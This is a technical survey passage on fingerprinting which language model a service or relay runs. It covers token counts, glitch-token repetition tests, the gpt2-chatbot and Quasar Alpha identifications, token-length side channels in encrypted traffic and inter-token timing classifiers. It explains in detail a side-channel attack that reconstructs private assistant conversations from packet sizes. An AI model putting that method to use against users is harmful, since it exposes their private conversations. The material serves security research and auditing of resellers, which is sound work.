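The tokenizers of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 look the same if a tester compares only total token counts. Subtracting the count for a base prompt removes the frame and reveals the difference between three tokens and four. It also removes the main difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on an anonymous service, a system prompt of unknown length would hide that difference even without subtraction.

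According to *ctok*, only Opus 5 ignores spaces at the end of a message, so a tester can check for it by comparing the token counts of the same text with and without them. Text counts can't distinguish between Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, because Anthropic says a prompt has the same count on all six models.

According to Summerville's article, OpenRouter records two token counts for each request. One is the provider's own. The other comes from a rule called QuadChars, which counts every four printable ASCII characters (the basic English letters, digits and symbols) as one token and any other character as a token by itself. QuadChars treats all models alike, so its counts can't be used to identify a tokenizer. It would count a fifteen-digit number as at most four tokens. The count in the Pony Alpha test was nine, so davedean must have been reading the provider's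 figure.

### Why some strings come back wrong

In 2023 Willison reported that GPT-4 could not repeat the string " davidjl", with a space in front, and instead gave back "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The string has its own entry in GPT-4's vocabulary. Willison suggested that it came from a Reddit user who had posted 163,477 times in a counting forum.

People call these entries glitch tokens, and they arise because a developer builds the tokenizer and the model separately, often from different text. A string that is frequent in the tokenizer's sample gets its own token, even if every occurrence comes from one unusual source. Land and Bartolo (below) traced one token in the code model StarCoder2, a word for a Swiss German dialect, to a single file of answers to a word game. If the model's training data contains little or no text from such sources, the model gets almost no training on the token.

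A language model doesn't see the letters inside a token. It reads an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and learns useful values for it only from text in which the token appears. Without such text, the embedding stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, so it gives the model almost no information about the token. The model also has trouble writing the token, because each training step lowers the probability of tokens that were not the right continuation, and a token that is never right ends up with a probability close to zero. Both problems make it hard for the model to repeat the token when asked.

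### Finding glitch tokens

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) automated the search for under-trained tokens in models whose weights are public. The title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", the best-known glitch token. The program first sets aside vocabulary entries that no ordinary text can produce, then ranks the rest by how under-trained they look.

The ranking works because unused tokens all receive similar updates during training, so their output embeddings point in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as spare slots that the developer reserved, to get a reference vector $u$.

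For each token, with output embedding $e$, they compute the cosine distance from this average,

$$1 - \frac{e\cdot u}{\|e\|\,\|u\|},$$

and the smaller the distance, the more suspect the token. Many models have a separate table of input embeddings. For those, the program simply looks for input embeddings that are unusually close to zero.

The program tests the most suspect 2% of tokens with prompts, because a suspicious embedding does not prove that the model misbehaves. The prompts are repetitive, so that a normal token would be a very likely continuation. If the model gives the token a probability below 1% on every prompt, the program counts it as confirmed. To see what the 2% cut-off missed, Land and Bartolo tested the entire vocabulary of one open model, OLMo v1.7. They confirmed 191 of its 49,575 tokens, and 175 of those were among the 993 on the short list.

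The study found under-trained tokens in every model tested, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The models, which include GPT-2, Llama 3 and the first Gemma models, date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The numbers tended to be highest where a developer had borrowed a large tokenizer and then trained the model on different data.

When the weights are private, a tester can still take candidate tokens from a related public vocabulary and ask the model to repeat them. Land and Bartolo tried this on several commercial models of the time. Mistral's "medium" model mishandled strings that are typically under-trained in Meta's Llama 2, which is consistent with a leak suggesting that Mistral had built it from Llama 2. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many candidates from their shared vocabulary, and GPT-4o, which has a new tokenizer, had different glitch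 tokens. For Claude, they took candidates from the Claude 2 tokenizer in Anthropic's published software. Some of these caused errors in Claude 2.1 but none did in Claude 3, as one would expect after a change of tokenizer.

### What a failed copy proves

A model fails to copy " SolidGoldMagikarp" only if its tokenizer treats the string as one token. A different tokenizer would split it into common fragments such as "Solid" and "Gold", which the model would copy easily. If a model fails to copy several strings that are single tokens in a particular vocabulary, but copies equally strange strings that are not, it very probably uses that vocabulary or one derived from it.

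Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama 3 and Stability AI's StableLM2 all built on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and inherited some of its glitch tokens, so a shared glitch token doesn't identify a model's developer. " ForCanBeConverted", for example, appeared in all three families and among the candidates for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A successful copy is much weaker evidence than a failed one, because a model may have seen the token often enough in training to repeat it. GPT-2, GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 share a tokenizer, yet Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. Failures therefore also depend on a model's training data, and they might help distinguish models that token counts cannot. But failures are noisy, and the tester would need to have run the same strings on each candidate model beforehand.

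### gpt2-chatbot: a tokenizer clue and an error message

In late April 2024 a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different models. Some people thought it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and others thought it was the 2019 GPT-2 with modern training. Best of AI's *GPT-2?* (2024) summarises a web page that collected evidence that OpenAI made the model. The page cited the model's use of OpenAI's tokenizer, the legal and emergency contact details it gave for its maker, and its vulnerability to attack prompts that worked on OpenAI's models.

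The Arena showed visitors text without token counts, so the claim about the tokenizer presumably rested on how the model handled particular strings. Slashdot's *Mysterious 'gpt2-chatbot' AI Model Appears Suddenly, Confuses Experts* quotes a limit of eight queries a day, which left visitors few chances to check the claim. Even if they had confirmed it, the model could have come from one of the other companies that had built on OpenAI's vocabulary.

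Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, reports that a rate-limit error message revealed details of OpenAI's API platform, confirming that OpenAI was serving the model. Neither the message nor the tokenizer showed which OpenAI model was answering. By then LMSYS had renamed the model and offered it only at random in anonymous comparisons, so testers could no longer choose to talk to it.

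### Quasar Alpha: one Chinese phrase and several loose identifiers

Testers found a more specific tokenizer clue in Quasar Alpha, which OpenRouter listed on 4 April 2025. 16x Prompt, a maker of coding tools, reports that a Reddit user noticed a translation error involving a nine-character Chinese phrase meaning roughly "leave something for the host". The whole phrase is one token in o200k_base, the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, and users had already reported the same error in GPT-4o.

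This is quite good evidence of which tokenizer the model uses, because few unrelated vocabularies would have a single token for such a long and odd phrase. But the test used only one string, sent through a third-party chat program, and 16x Prompt concedes that the program's connection to OpenRouter may have caused the error. It also notes that another lab could have used the same tokenizer. A client could have checked by comparing the token counts of a prompt with and without the phrase, which should add one token under o200k_base and probably several under most other tokenizers. 16x Prompt doesn't report anyone doing this.

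The case for OpenAI rested more on the server's responses. OpenRouter had hidden the developer's name but seems to have done little to hide other traces. Each answer's details included an upstream identifier beginning with "chatcmpl-", as OpenAI's do, and the identifiers for tool calls (requests by the model to run outside software) followed OpenAI's pattern. Kilo Code's *Quasar Alpha* adds that the service accepted a "name" field in messages, which only OpenAI and xAI supported. Neither account mentions OpenRouter trying to rewrite these identifiers. Sixteen months later, Ox Alpha's error messages still matched Z.ai's.

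Anyone can copy the "chatcmpl-" prefix, so 16x Prompt goes too far in saying that it appears only in OpenAI's API. Kilo Code names deliberate imitation as the alternative explanation. Another candidate was SILX AI, a small lab that had published models under the name Quasar. 16x Prompt thought this unlikely because OpenRouter was serving about ten billion tokens a day for the model, more than a small lab could easily handle.

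On 14 April, OpenRouter announced in *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) that both code-named models were test versions of GPT-4.1. Testers had correctly identified the company but could only guess at the exact model. Comparisons of writing style pointed towards GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and some people suggested a version of o4-mini. The Chinese phrase could not have distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-4.1, because it caused the same error in both.

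### When ordinary messages are all there is

The repetition test is the only one in this section that someone can use if they can only exchange ordinary messages with the model, such as the other party to a negotiation. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison describes a version in which the tester asks the model to repeat a string and nothing else. DeepSeek's models mistook " Nameeee" for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

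The test is harder to run in a real exchange. The space in front of a glitch token is often part of it, so the string has to appear mid-sentence, and any software that tidies the message may break it. An agent with narrow instructions may refuse to repeat odd strings, and a person who reviews its replies may correct them or wonder about the request. The test also needs control strings that look just as strange but are not single tokens in any suspected vocabulary, since a model that garbles those too is just bad at copying.

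The tester also needs a list of glitch tokens for each model that might be answering. These lists are easiest to make for models with public vocabularies and hardest for closed models like Claude. Land and Bartolo's candidate tokens had no effect on Claude 3. An agent that copies every string correctly may therefore be running on Claude, on a model whose developer removed its glitch tokens, or on a model that the tester's list doesn't cover.

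## Token lengths in encrypted traffic: the 2024 study of AI assistants

Most of the methods described so far require sending the model a chosen string. An on-path observer can't do that and sees only encrypted packets, but if the server sends each token in its own message, the packet sizes show how long each token is. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues made this channel widely known in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024). They used it to reconstruct private conversations, not to identify models, but token lengths depend on the tokenizer, so they also carry some information about which model is answering.

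### Why encryption keeps the size

The stream-type ciphers in modern TLS generate random-looking bytes from a secret key and combine them with the message one byte at a time, so each byte of text becomes one byte of ciphertext. TLS also adds a short authentication tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. McDonald and Bar Or cite this tag as an example of what makes up the constant $C$ in their size relation. They also note that the relation ignores compression. Compressing messages before encryption would weaken the link between size and text length, but the vendors that Weiss and colleagues examined generally did not compress, pad or encode their traffic.

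TLS is known to reveal the length of the data it carries. In a draft revision of TLS 1.3, IETF (2024), the body that writes internet standards, stated that the protocol "does not hide the length of the data it transmits". Either end of a connection can optionally add padding to obscure the length.

### From packet sizes to token lengths

Let $s_i$ be the size of the $i$-th message, $\ell_i$ the length of the $i$-th token and $h$ the fixed overhead, meaning everything in the message except the text. If the server sends each token by itself, then

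$$s_i = h + \ell_i,$$

and an observer who knows $h$ can subtract it. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* has an example from the company's own service, which was running Meta's Llama 2. The packet for "Port" was 95 bytes long and the one for "ug" was 93, so the overhead was 91 bytes in both cases.

The difference between those two packets shows only that the second token is two characters shorter than the first. To get the lengths themselves, the observer needs $h$. Weiss and colleagues suggest finding it by opening an account and inspecting one's own traffic, or by assuming that the smallest packet holds a one-character token.

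Some services repeated the whole answer so far in every message. The size is then

$$s_i = h + \sum_{j=1}^{i}\ell_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_i - s_{i-1} = \ell_i,$$

and the overhead cancels out. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both worked this way when the team recorded their traffic. The messages grew until they no longer fitted into one packet, so the observer had to put the pieces back together first. In ChatGPT's web version, a message of more than 1,172 bytes spilled over into further packets, each with its own 28-byte header.

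(Both relations treat one character as one byte. This holds for plain English text, which the study assumed, but not for Chinese or emoji.)

### Which assistants leaked, and how much

Weiss and colleagues looked at 15 services and marked ten as exposed: ChatGPT, OpenAI's marketplace of customised chatbots, OpenAI's API, Copilot, Anthropic's Claude, and tools from Writesonic, Notion, ClickUp, TextCortex and CKSource. Three others, from Quora, Perplexity and CopyAI, were possibly exposed. They did not mark Google's Bard or GitHub Copilot as exposed. These results describe early 2024, before most vendors changed their systems in response.

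The team trained a language model to translate token lengths back into text, using pairs of GPT-4 answers and their length sequences. They tested it on 10,000 further answers. For the first segment of an answer, roughly its opening sentence, 27% of the reconstructions were very close to the original and 53% conveyed the topic. For whole answers, 38% conveyed the topic.

The team counted a reconstruction as conveying the topic if it scored above 0.5 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, a cut-off they chose after asking 100 people to judge 50 reconstructions. This criterion is generous. One reconstruction that counted as a success turned a sentence about alcohol harming the liver into one about alcohol harming sleep. The success rate also depended heavily on the attacker's training data. It fell from 53% to 28% on topics unlike those in the training data, and was about 5% for a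 version trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4 answers.

On recorded traffic, the results varied with how each service packed its tokens:

| Service | Topic conveyed, no grouping by load | Topic conveyed, with grouping |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a browser | 38.2% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI's marketplace | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| OpenAI's API, which always sent tokens in pairs | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 40.9% | 30.2% |

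Weiss and colleagues trained their attack only on GPT-4 answers, and they present the Copilot result as evidence that it transfers between assistants. But they also list Copilot as running on GPT-4, so the attack carried over to another vendor's servers and message format while the underlying model was probably much the same. The result is weaker evidence that a program trained on one model's token lengths would work on a model with a different tokenizer. Cloudflare tried the method with other prompts and other models and found that accuracy "varied immensely". One would expect this if token lengths depend on the tokenizer, although differences in writing style could also explain it.

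### One sentence, two tokenizers

Different models' tokenizers can split the same word into tokens of different lengths. In an example from *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's tokenizer splits "severability" into "sever" and "ability" (lengths 5 and 7), while GPT's splits it into "se", "ver" and "ability" (lengths 2, 3 and 7).

A whole sentence shows more of the differences. Take "I'm sorry, the house was built in 2017.", which has 39 characters, and split it with the public tokenizers of GPT-4 and Llama 2:

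| Tokenizer | Lengths in order | Tokens | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1, 2, 6, 1, 4, 6, 4, 6, 3, 1, 3, 1, 1 | 13 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 | 1, 1, 1, 6, 1, 4, 6, 4, 6, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 2.4 |

Both tokenizers split the middle of the sentence the same way, because both have an entry for each of these common words. They also attach the space before a word to that word, so "house" has length 6.

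The differences come from the apostrophe and the year. GPT-4's tokenizer keeps "'m" together, while Llama 2's separates the apostrophe from the letter. GPT-4's tokenizer splits digits into groups of up to three, so the year becomes "201" and "7", while Llama 2's makes each digit its own token.

Both tokenizers make the space before the year a separate token. GPT-2's older tokenizer instead has a single entry for the space and year together, so it would produce one token of length 5 where GPT-4's produces three tokens of lengths 1, 3 and 1.

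Line breaks distinguish GPT-4 from Llama 2 more often than dates do, because chat assistants write many lists. When a list begins with a colon, a blank line and "1.", GPT-4's tokenizer merges the colon with the line breaks, and Weiss and colleagues give the token lengths as 3, 1, 1. Llama 2's tokenizer makes each line break a separate token, so the same text becomes five tokens of length 1.

The example also shows a weakness in the study's shortcut for finding sentence boundaries. The team cut the sequence at tokens of length 1, which they considered almost certain to be punctuation, but only two of the five such tokens in the GPT-4 sequence above are punctuation marks. The others are "I", the space before the year and the "7". The team's language model learned to handle such errors, but the same rule would make many more wrong cuts in Llama 2 sequences.

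### When the observer doesn't know the text

Anyone who knows the text can tell these two tokenizers apart almost immediately. In the sentence about the house, the second token has length 2 under GPT-4's tokenizer and length 1 under Llama 2's. A relay's customer knows the text because the answer appears on their screen.

An outside observer sees only the token lengths, and many texts fit the same lengths. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the first blank is a four-letter noun and the second a five-letter noun. They count at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so there are at least 796,400 ways to complete the sentence.

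Many sequences of token lengths also fit both tokenizers. Both split "I need more details about your home." into tokens of length 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, so an observer who sees those lengths learns almost nothing about the model.

The observer therefore has to rely on averages. Suppose that a share $p(\ell)$ of all tokens has length $\ell$ under the true tokenizer and a share $q(\ell)$ under the alternative. If each token is treated as an independent draw, it contributes on average

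$$D = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\ln\frac{p(\ell)}{q(\ell)}$$

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true tokenizer. Starting from even odds, reaching $K$ to 1 takes about $\ln K / D$ tokens.

With invented numbers, suppose one-character tokens make up 25% of one tokenizer's output and 20% of the other's, and the observer looks at nothing else. Then

$$D = 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.20} + 0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.80} \approx 0.0074.$$

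Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 400 tokens, or roughly two answers, since the GPT-4 answers in the study's dataset averaged about 220 tokens. If the shares were 21% and 20%, it would take nearly 10,000 tokens, or more than 40 answers.

An observer who used all the lengths and their order would need fewer tokens than this. But the subject of the conversation can affect the lengths more than the tokenizer does. An answer full of dates and prices has a higher share of one-character tokens under both tokenizers, so GPT-4 writing about the history of a building might produce token lengths similar to Llama 2's when it writes about friendship. Collecting more tokens from the same answer doesn't help much. The observer needs answers on many subjects, or a good idea of what the conversation is about.

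Assistants' habit of opening with stock phrases may make the task easier. Weiss and colleagues found that their program was particularly good at inferring these openings, such as a disclaimer that the assistant has no personal beliefs. An observer who suspects that an answer begins with a known phrase can work out the phrase's token lengths under each tokenizer and see which match the traffic. For those few tokens, the observer has nearly as much to go on as the relay's customer.

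### The tokenizer's sign and the provider's

Each packet size is the sum of the length $\ell_i$ and the overhead $h$. The length depends on the tokenizer and on what the model wrote, while the overhead depends on how the provider wraps the text. The provider also determines whether each packet carries one token, a pair of tokens or the whole answer so far.

In Cloudflare's format, for example, the text sits in a field called "response". Renaming this field "text" would make every packet four bytes shorter without changing the model.

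The services in these studies differed quite visibly in their wrapping:

| Service | Sign in the traffic |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT in a browser (2024) | About 4,200 bytes before the answer starts, and a jump of 71 bytes at the end |
| Microsoft Copilot (2024) | An opening of varying length, sent with the first token, that includes web addresses |
| OpenAI's API (2024) | Tokens in pairs |
| Cloudflare, running Llama 2 (2024) | 91 bytes of overhead on each token |
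| DeepSeek's chatbot (2025) | 102 bytes of overhead on each token |
| DeepSeek's API (2025) | 264 bytes of overhead for each token, with up to three tokens in most packets |

The two DeepSeek rows show most clearly that overhead isn't a property of the model, since the same company wraps its output in 102 bytes in one product and 264 in the other. Its API also repeats the overhead for every token in a packet, so the packet size reveals how many tokens are inside. In *NetEcho*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an 804-byte packet, which holds three tokens totaling 12 characters because 804 is three times 264 plus 12.

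Recognising a wrapper takes far fewer packets than comparing average lengths, but it gives an observer evidence about the provider's software, not about the model, because a provider may serve a dozen models in the same wrapper and a relay may put its own wrapper around somebody else's model.

The wrapper is also becoming a weaker sign of the provider. Zhang and colleagues found that most vendors return responses in OpenAI's format, as does much of the software for running open models. The formats can still differ in small ways. For example, an OpenAI-style message normally repeats the model's name in every chunk, so a longer name makes $h$ larger. This gives the observer a clue to the reported name, but a dishonest reseller would falsify that name.

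A single provider's packing can also vary. ChatGPT's servers grouped tokens more at some times of day than at others, and an observer who mistook a group for a single token would overestimate the tokenizer's average token length. Overestimating $h$ by one byte makes every token look one character too short. In the sentence about the house, the two tokenizers' mean token lengths differ by only about half a character, so either mistake could lead the observer to the wrong tokenizer.

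### What the study leaves to inference

The attacker in Weiss and colleagues' study first filters traffic by the server's internet address and protocol, so they know which assistant the victim is using, and then applies rules written for that service. The attack therefore does not need to identify the model from token lengths, and the study did not test whether this is possible.

*NetEcho* likewise starts from an attacker who knows the model. Zhang and colleagues cite the timing work of Alhazbi and colleagues for this assumption.

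Weiss and colleagues recorded real traffic and showed that packet sizes reveal token lengths. Token lengths depend on the tokenizer because it determines how text is split, which anyone can check on a public vocabulary. To identify a model from packet sizes, one would also have to infer the tokenizer from the token lengths of an unknown text, which the study doesn't test. Even then, as with token counting, the tokenizer might not identify the exact model, since related models often share a vocabulary.

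The study gives indirect evidence that token lengths depend on the model as well as the tokenizer. The reconstruction program's success rate was about ten times higher after training on GPT-4's answers than after training on web text. GPT-4's phrasing evidently affects the sequence of lengths, and two models that share a tokenizer may phrase their answers differently. Only experiments designed to identify models, such as those in which Pouryousef and colleagues trained classifiers on packet sizes and times, can show whether the differences are large enough to tell such models apart.

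## Identifying models by the time between tokens

A model needs about the same amount of computing to produce any token, so the time it takes depends much less on the text than the token's length does. Alhazbi and colleagues used this regularity to identify models from encrypted traffic, without reading or choosing the text.

### Why each token takes a characteristic time

A model first processes the whole prompt and then writes its answer token by token. *Mirage* (2026) accordingly splits the delay that a client sees for an answer of $N$ tokens into two parts:

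$$\text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N}\text{ITL}_i.$$

The time to first token (TTFT) is mostly spent on queueing and processing the prompt. The inter-token time $\text{ITL}_i$ is the time between tokens $i-1$ and $i$. Fingerprinting uses inter-token times because they are steadier than TTFT. *LatencyPrism* (2026), a paper on monitoring model servers, reports that prompts of equal length can take very different times to process, depending on how much earlier work the server can reuse.

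For every output token, the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory and compute with them, so a larger model is usually slower on the same machine. The time per token also depends on the model's architecture, including how many layers it has and whether it uses all its parameters for each token. A faster accelerator shortens the time for every model.

An observer on the network can measure only the packet inter-arrival time, the gap between one packet's arrival and the next. If each packet carries five tokens, that gap is roughly the sum of five inter-token times.

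### Sixteen small models on one graphics card

Alhazbi and colleagues first measured token timing without a network. They ran 16 open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, on a single PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They used Ollama, which runs open models locally and records when it creates each token. All the models received the same prompts. In a separate comparison, six of them repeated the same text, so that wording could not explain the differences in their timing.

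The team then measured packet inter-arrival times on a local network and over the internet. The table gives the means for six of the models in milliseconds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Same machine | Local network | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.9 (0.4) | 3.2 (5.7) | 57.0 (100.9) |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.2 (0.6) | 6.4 (5.0) | 125.5 (186.9) |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3 (0.6) | 6.6 (5.5) | 115.4 (187.4) |
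| Granite 3 MoE 3B | 7.2 (0.2) | 7.5 (5.4) | 130.7 (200.6) |
| Ministral 8B | 8.6 (0.6) | 8.7 (5.4) | 114.7 (158.6) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 (0.7) | 10.3 (6.9) | 176.0 (306.1) |

On the same machine, larger models in a family were slower. Meta's Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters took 2.9, 4.4 and 7.0 ms per token. Size was not the only factor, since IBM's Granite MoE has about 3 billion parameters but took 7.2 ms, longer than Llama 2 with 7 billion. Granite MoE was slow even though it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token and so might be expected to run faster than an ordinary model of its size.

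Alhazbi and colleagues conclude that each model has its own timing profile. For most pairs the difference is obvious, but Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B differ by only 0.09 ms, much less than the variation from one token to the next. An observer can still separate two such models by averaging over enough tokens. The average of $n$ gaps has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For both averages to lie two standard errors from a boundary between them, the observer needs about

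$$n = \left(\frac{2(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}\right)^2$$

gaps, if the gaps are independent. For Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, that is about 630 tokens, or four seconds of output.

The shape of the distribution also helps identify the model. The times between tokens had a sharp peak for Llama 3.2 1B and were more spread out for Llama 2 7B.

### What the internet did to the averages

On the local network, the means rose by less than a millisecond. The standard deviations grew to between 5 and 9 ms, about as large as the means, although Alhazbi and colleagues describe the added variability as minimal. The models' distributions overlapped more but were still recognisable.

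In the last setting, the server stayed in Qatar and the client was in Sweden. Traffic went through a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. The mean gaps ranged from 57 to 176 ms, and the standard deviations from 101 to 306 ms.

For example, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B had mean gaps of 6.3 and 8.6 ms on the same machine, and by the formula above an observer could tell them apart after two tokens. Over the internet the means were 115.4 and 114.7 ms, so the smaller model looked slightly slower. To separate them by the average alone, an observer would need about 880,000 gaps, or 28 hours of continuous streaming, assuming that such a small difference is real.

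Alhazbi and colleagues blame network conditions such as jitter and congestion for the change. These can explain the greater spread but probably not the higher means. If an answer consists of $M$ packets and packet $i$ arrives at $t_i^{a}$, the average gap is

$$\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M-1}\left(t_{i+1}^{a}-t_i^{a}\right) = \frac{t_M^{a}-t_1^{a}}{M-1},$$

so the delays of all the packets between the first and the last cancel out. If each packet still carried one token, Mistral 7B would have averaged close to 6.3 ms in Sweden too.

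More likely, something along the route put many tokens into each packet. For 15 of the 16 models, the mean gap over the internet was 17 to 21 times the mean on the same machine, which is consistent with about 18 tokens per packet. The factor for Ministral 8B was only 13, which is why its mean gap ended up level with Mistral 7B's. Ollama repeats the model's name in every message, so a model installed under a longer name would fit fewer tokens into a packet. If this explains Ministral 8B's lower factor, which is only a guess, the two averages became indistinguishable because of how the software wrapped the text.

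Even over the internet, the average time between tokens distinguished models of very different speeds. By the same formula, an observer would need about 50 packets to tell Llama 3.2 1B from Gemma 2 9B.

### From packets to 36 features

To recover more than the average, the team trained a neural network on the traffic between Qatar and Sweden. They first gave it the raw packet sizes and inter-arrival times. The network learned to label its training recordings but did badly on the fifth of the data that the team had held back. It had overfitted, memorising noise in the training data instead of learning patterns that would recur.

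They then summarised the traffic before training. A window half a second long moves along the recording in steps of a tenth of a second, and at each step a program calculates 36 features from the packets inside it. Some are simple, such as the mean gap, its standard deviation and the packet rate. Others describe patterns, such as how regularly the gaps rise and fall. One feature, burstiness, is

$$\frac{\sigma-\mu}{\sigma+\mu},$$

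where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps. It is −1 for a perfectly even stream and approaches 1 when short flurries alternate with long pauses. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures in the table give −0.73 on the same machine and 0.28 over the internet.

With average gaps of 57 to 176 ms, a half-second window contains only about three to nine packets, too few to estimate the spread of the gaps well. The neural network therefore reads 128 consecutive windows, which cover about 13 seconds. Its main part is a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence step by step in both directions and keeps a memory of what it has read. An attention mechanism gives more weight to the most informative windows. The last layer divides 100% probability among the models on the list, and the model with the highest share is the answer.

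To help with uneven data, the team also trained with focal loss, which multiplies the usual penalty by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct model. A sample the classifier gets right with 90% confidence then counts for a hundredth of its usual penalty, so training concentrates on the hard cases. The team also standardised each sample separately to reduce the effect of different networks. Depending on how they did this, it may have removed much of the information about average speed and left mainly the pattern of changes.

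With the features, accuracy on the held-back data rose close to the accuracy on the training data. This comparison may be too favourable, because successive samples start only four windows apart and so share 124 of their 128 windows. If the team chose the held-back fifth of the samples at random, almost every held-back sample had a near-copy in the training data. The final tests avoided this problem by using newly recorded traffic.

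On new recordings of the 16 open models, the classifier's precision, recall and F1 scores were above 0.85 for most models. The exceptions were mainly Microsoft's Phi models, with scores of around 0.6 to 0.7. The classifier confused Phi 3 and Phi 3.5, which have the same number of parameters.

This is the study's best evidence that the traffic identifies the model itself, because the same graphics card, software and tunnel served all 16 models. It is weaker evidence that the identification comes from timing, because at least 11 of the 36 formulas include packet size, which depends on the tokenizer, the wording of the answer and, with Ollama, the length of the model's name. Alhazbi and colleagues do not report a test with the timing features alone, so packet size may explain much of the result they attribute to "rhythm" in their title.

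### Ten commercial models

The second half of the study used three vendors' own chat websites. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI; Claude Haiku, Sonnet 3.5 and Opus from Anthropic; and Pixtral Large, Large 2, Small and Nemo from Mistral. The team recorded about 3,000 seconds of traffic per model for training, and 1,000 seconds for each of three tests.

The score they report is the weighted F1, an average of the models' F1 scores in which models with more samples count for more.

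| Test | Change from training | Weighted F1 | Weakest results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another day | Date | 85% | Mistral Large 2, Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
| Another network | Client in Sweden instead of Qatar | 74% | GPT-4o mini |
| VPN | Traffic routed through a server in Germany | 71% | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 |

The difference between the last two scores may not mean much, because a recording of 1,000 seconds contains only about 75 separate stretches of 13 seconds, and stretches from the same conversation probably resemble each other. The drop from 85% is larger and easy to explain, since the classifier was trained on one network's jitter and tested on another's. A client in Sweden may also reach a different data centre from a client in Qatar, so the second test may have changed the server as well as the route.

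Most errors confused models from the same vendor, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, or Mistral Large 2 and Nemo. These errors hardly matter to a customer who only wants to know whether a service is reselling OpenAI's models, but they are the important ones for a customer who paid for GPT-4o and suspects the service is using GPT-4o mini.

All three scores also depend on the list of models being short. In the later benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the accuracy of a baseline with 35 features fell from 76.0% to 48.8% as the list grew from five models to twenty.

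### How much of the sign belongs to the website

Each vendor's website wraps and sends text in its own way, so a classifier that learned only to recognise the three websites would never confuse models from different vendors. The errors in the study follow the pattern one would expect if the website supplied much of the signal. Alhazbi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the confusion may arise because the models run on the same company's servers.

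The traffic must also have differed between models on the same website. A classifier that always identified the vendor and then guessed among its models would be right 30% of the time, assuming equal numbers of samples, and even the VPN result is far above that.

The cause of those differences is harder to establish. A vendor may run its small and large models on different accelerators, or give one of them more capacity because more people use it. Either would produce a stable difference in timing that has little to do with the models' architecture. Separating these causes would require running the same model on two vendors' systems, or two models on identical systems. The tests of the 16 open models come close to the second experiment, but those models are far smaller than the commercial ones. Alhazbi and colleagues expected larger models to be easier to recognise because they do more computing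 per token. The commercial scores neither confirm nor refute this, because the commercial models differed in their servers and websites as well as in size.

A fingerprint recorded on one of a vendor's products may not identify the same model on another. According to Zhang and colleagues in *NetEcho*, OpenAI padded the traffic of its chat website but not of its API, where it packed a varying number of tokens into each packet. Fingerprints of GPT-4o recorded on the website would therefore probably match its API traffic poorly.

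### Why a VPN is not a relay

None of the three commercial tests included the dishonest relay that motivates the study. The VPN test also sent traffic through a third party, but a VPN passes on encrypted packets without opening the messages inside. A relay decrypts the provider's answer and sends the text to the customer in its own messages, which may use a different wrapper and different packet sizes. The relay would also normally use the provider's API, not its chat website, so a customer with references from chat websites would be comparing the wrong traffic.

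A relay may change the timing by accident. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists fluctuating latency among the problems of such relays, along with possible model switching in response to cost or delay. A relay that spreads requests over several providers would give the customer a mixture of timing patterns.

Because the classifier always names a model from its list, it also can't confirm that a company trained its own model, and would identify that model as GPT-4o or one of the other nine. To be usable, the test would need a "none of these" option and a measurement of how often it still mistakes a company's own model for a listed one. The published scores come from closed-world tests, which include only listed models, so they don't measure this error.

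### Hardware, shared servers and old references

When the team ran the small models on the PC's ordinary processor instead of its graphics card, the mean times per token rose from 3–10 ms to 20–140 ms. Alhazbi and colleagues consider this manageable because a service's hardware rarely changes and testers can record new references for it. This works for people testing their own servers, but customers of a commercial service can't see its hardware and may not know when it has changed.

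It is therefore hard to infer a model's size from its speed unless the hardware is known. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, running on four Nvidia H100 data-centre accelerators, took between 19.1 and 19.9 ms per token for prompts of 200 to 5,000 tokens. This steadiness supports the idea of a characteristic time. But the quickest of the small models on the PC's processor was about as fast, though Llama 3.3 has at least seven times as many parameters as any of them.

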